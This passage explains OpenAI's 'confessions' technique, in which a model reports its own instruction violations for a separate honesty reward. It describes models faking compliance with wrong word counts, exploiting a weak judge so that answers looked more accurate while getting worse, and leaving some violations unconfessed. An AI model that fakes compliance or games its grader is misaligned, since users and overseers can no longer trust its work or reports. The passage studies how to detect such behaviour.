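Another approach is to keep the imperfect reward for the main answer and ask the model afterwards what it did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early test with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model writes a report that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

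In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count, sometimes wrong, after each sentence to make it look as if it had complied. In its confession, it admitted that it had not. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI researchers compare such confessions to an anonymous tip line where the model can report itself and still keep what it gained from the bad behaviour.

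In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Because this is a share of all cases, the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke them half the time, and 44% if it broke them 10% of the time.

The more informative experiment used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which appeared to become more accurate while their true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more honest, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI thinks this is because an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one that satisfies the judge. This may not hold for more capable models or longer training,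 and OpenAI describes its experiments as limited in scale.

A model can confess only to what it recognises. According to OpenAI, most missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Confessions may therefore do little about answers that are persuasive because the model has the facts wrong. For instance, the prosecutor model that Wei and colleagues trained became worse at recognising what it had made up.

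Confessions also leave the reward for misleading in place, because the model keeps whatever reward its answer earned. Developers can use confessions to estimate how often training rewards bad behaviour, then improve the tests or instructions. If they instead penalised answers the model confessed to, or showed evaluators the confessions before they judged the answers, confessing would reduce the model's reward and give it a reason to hide its faults again.
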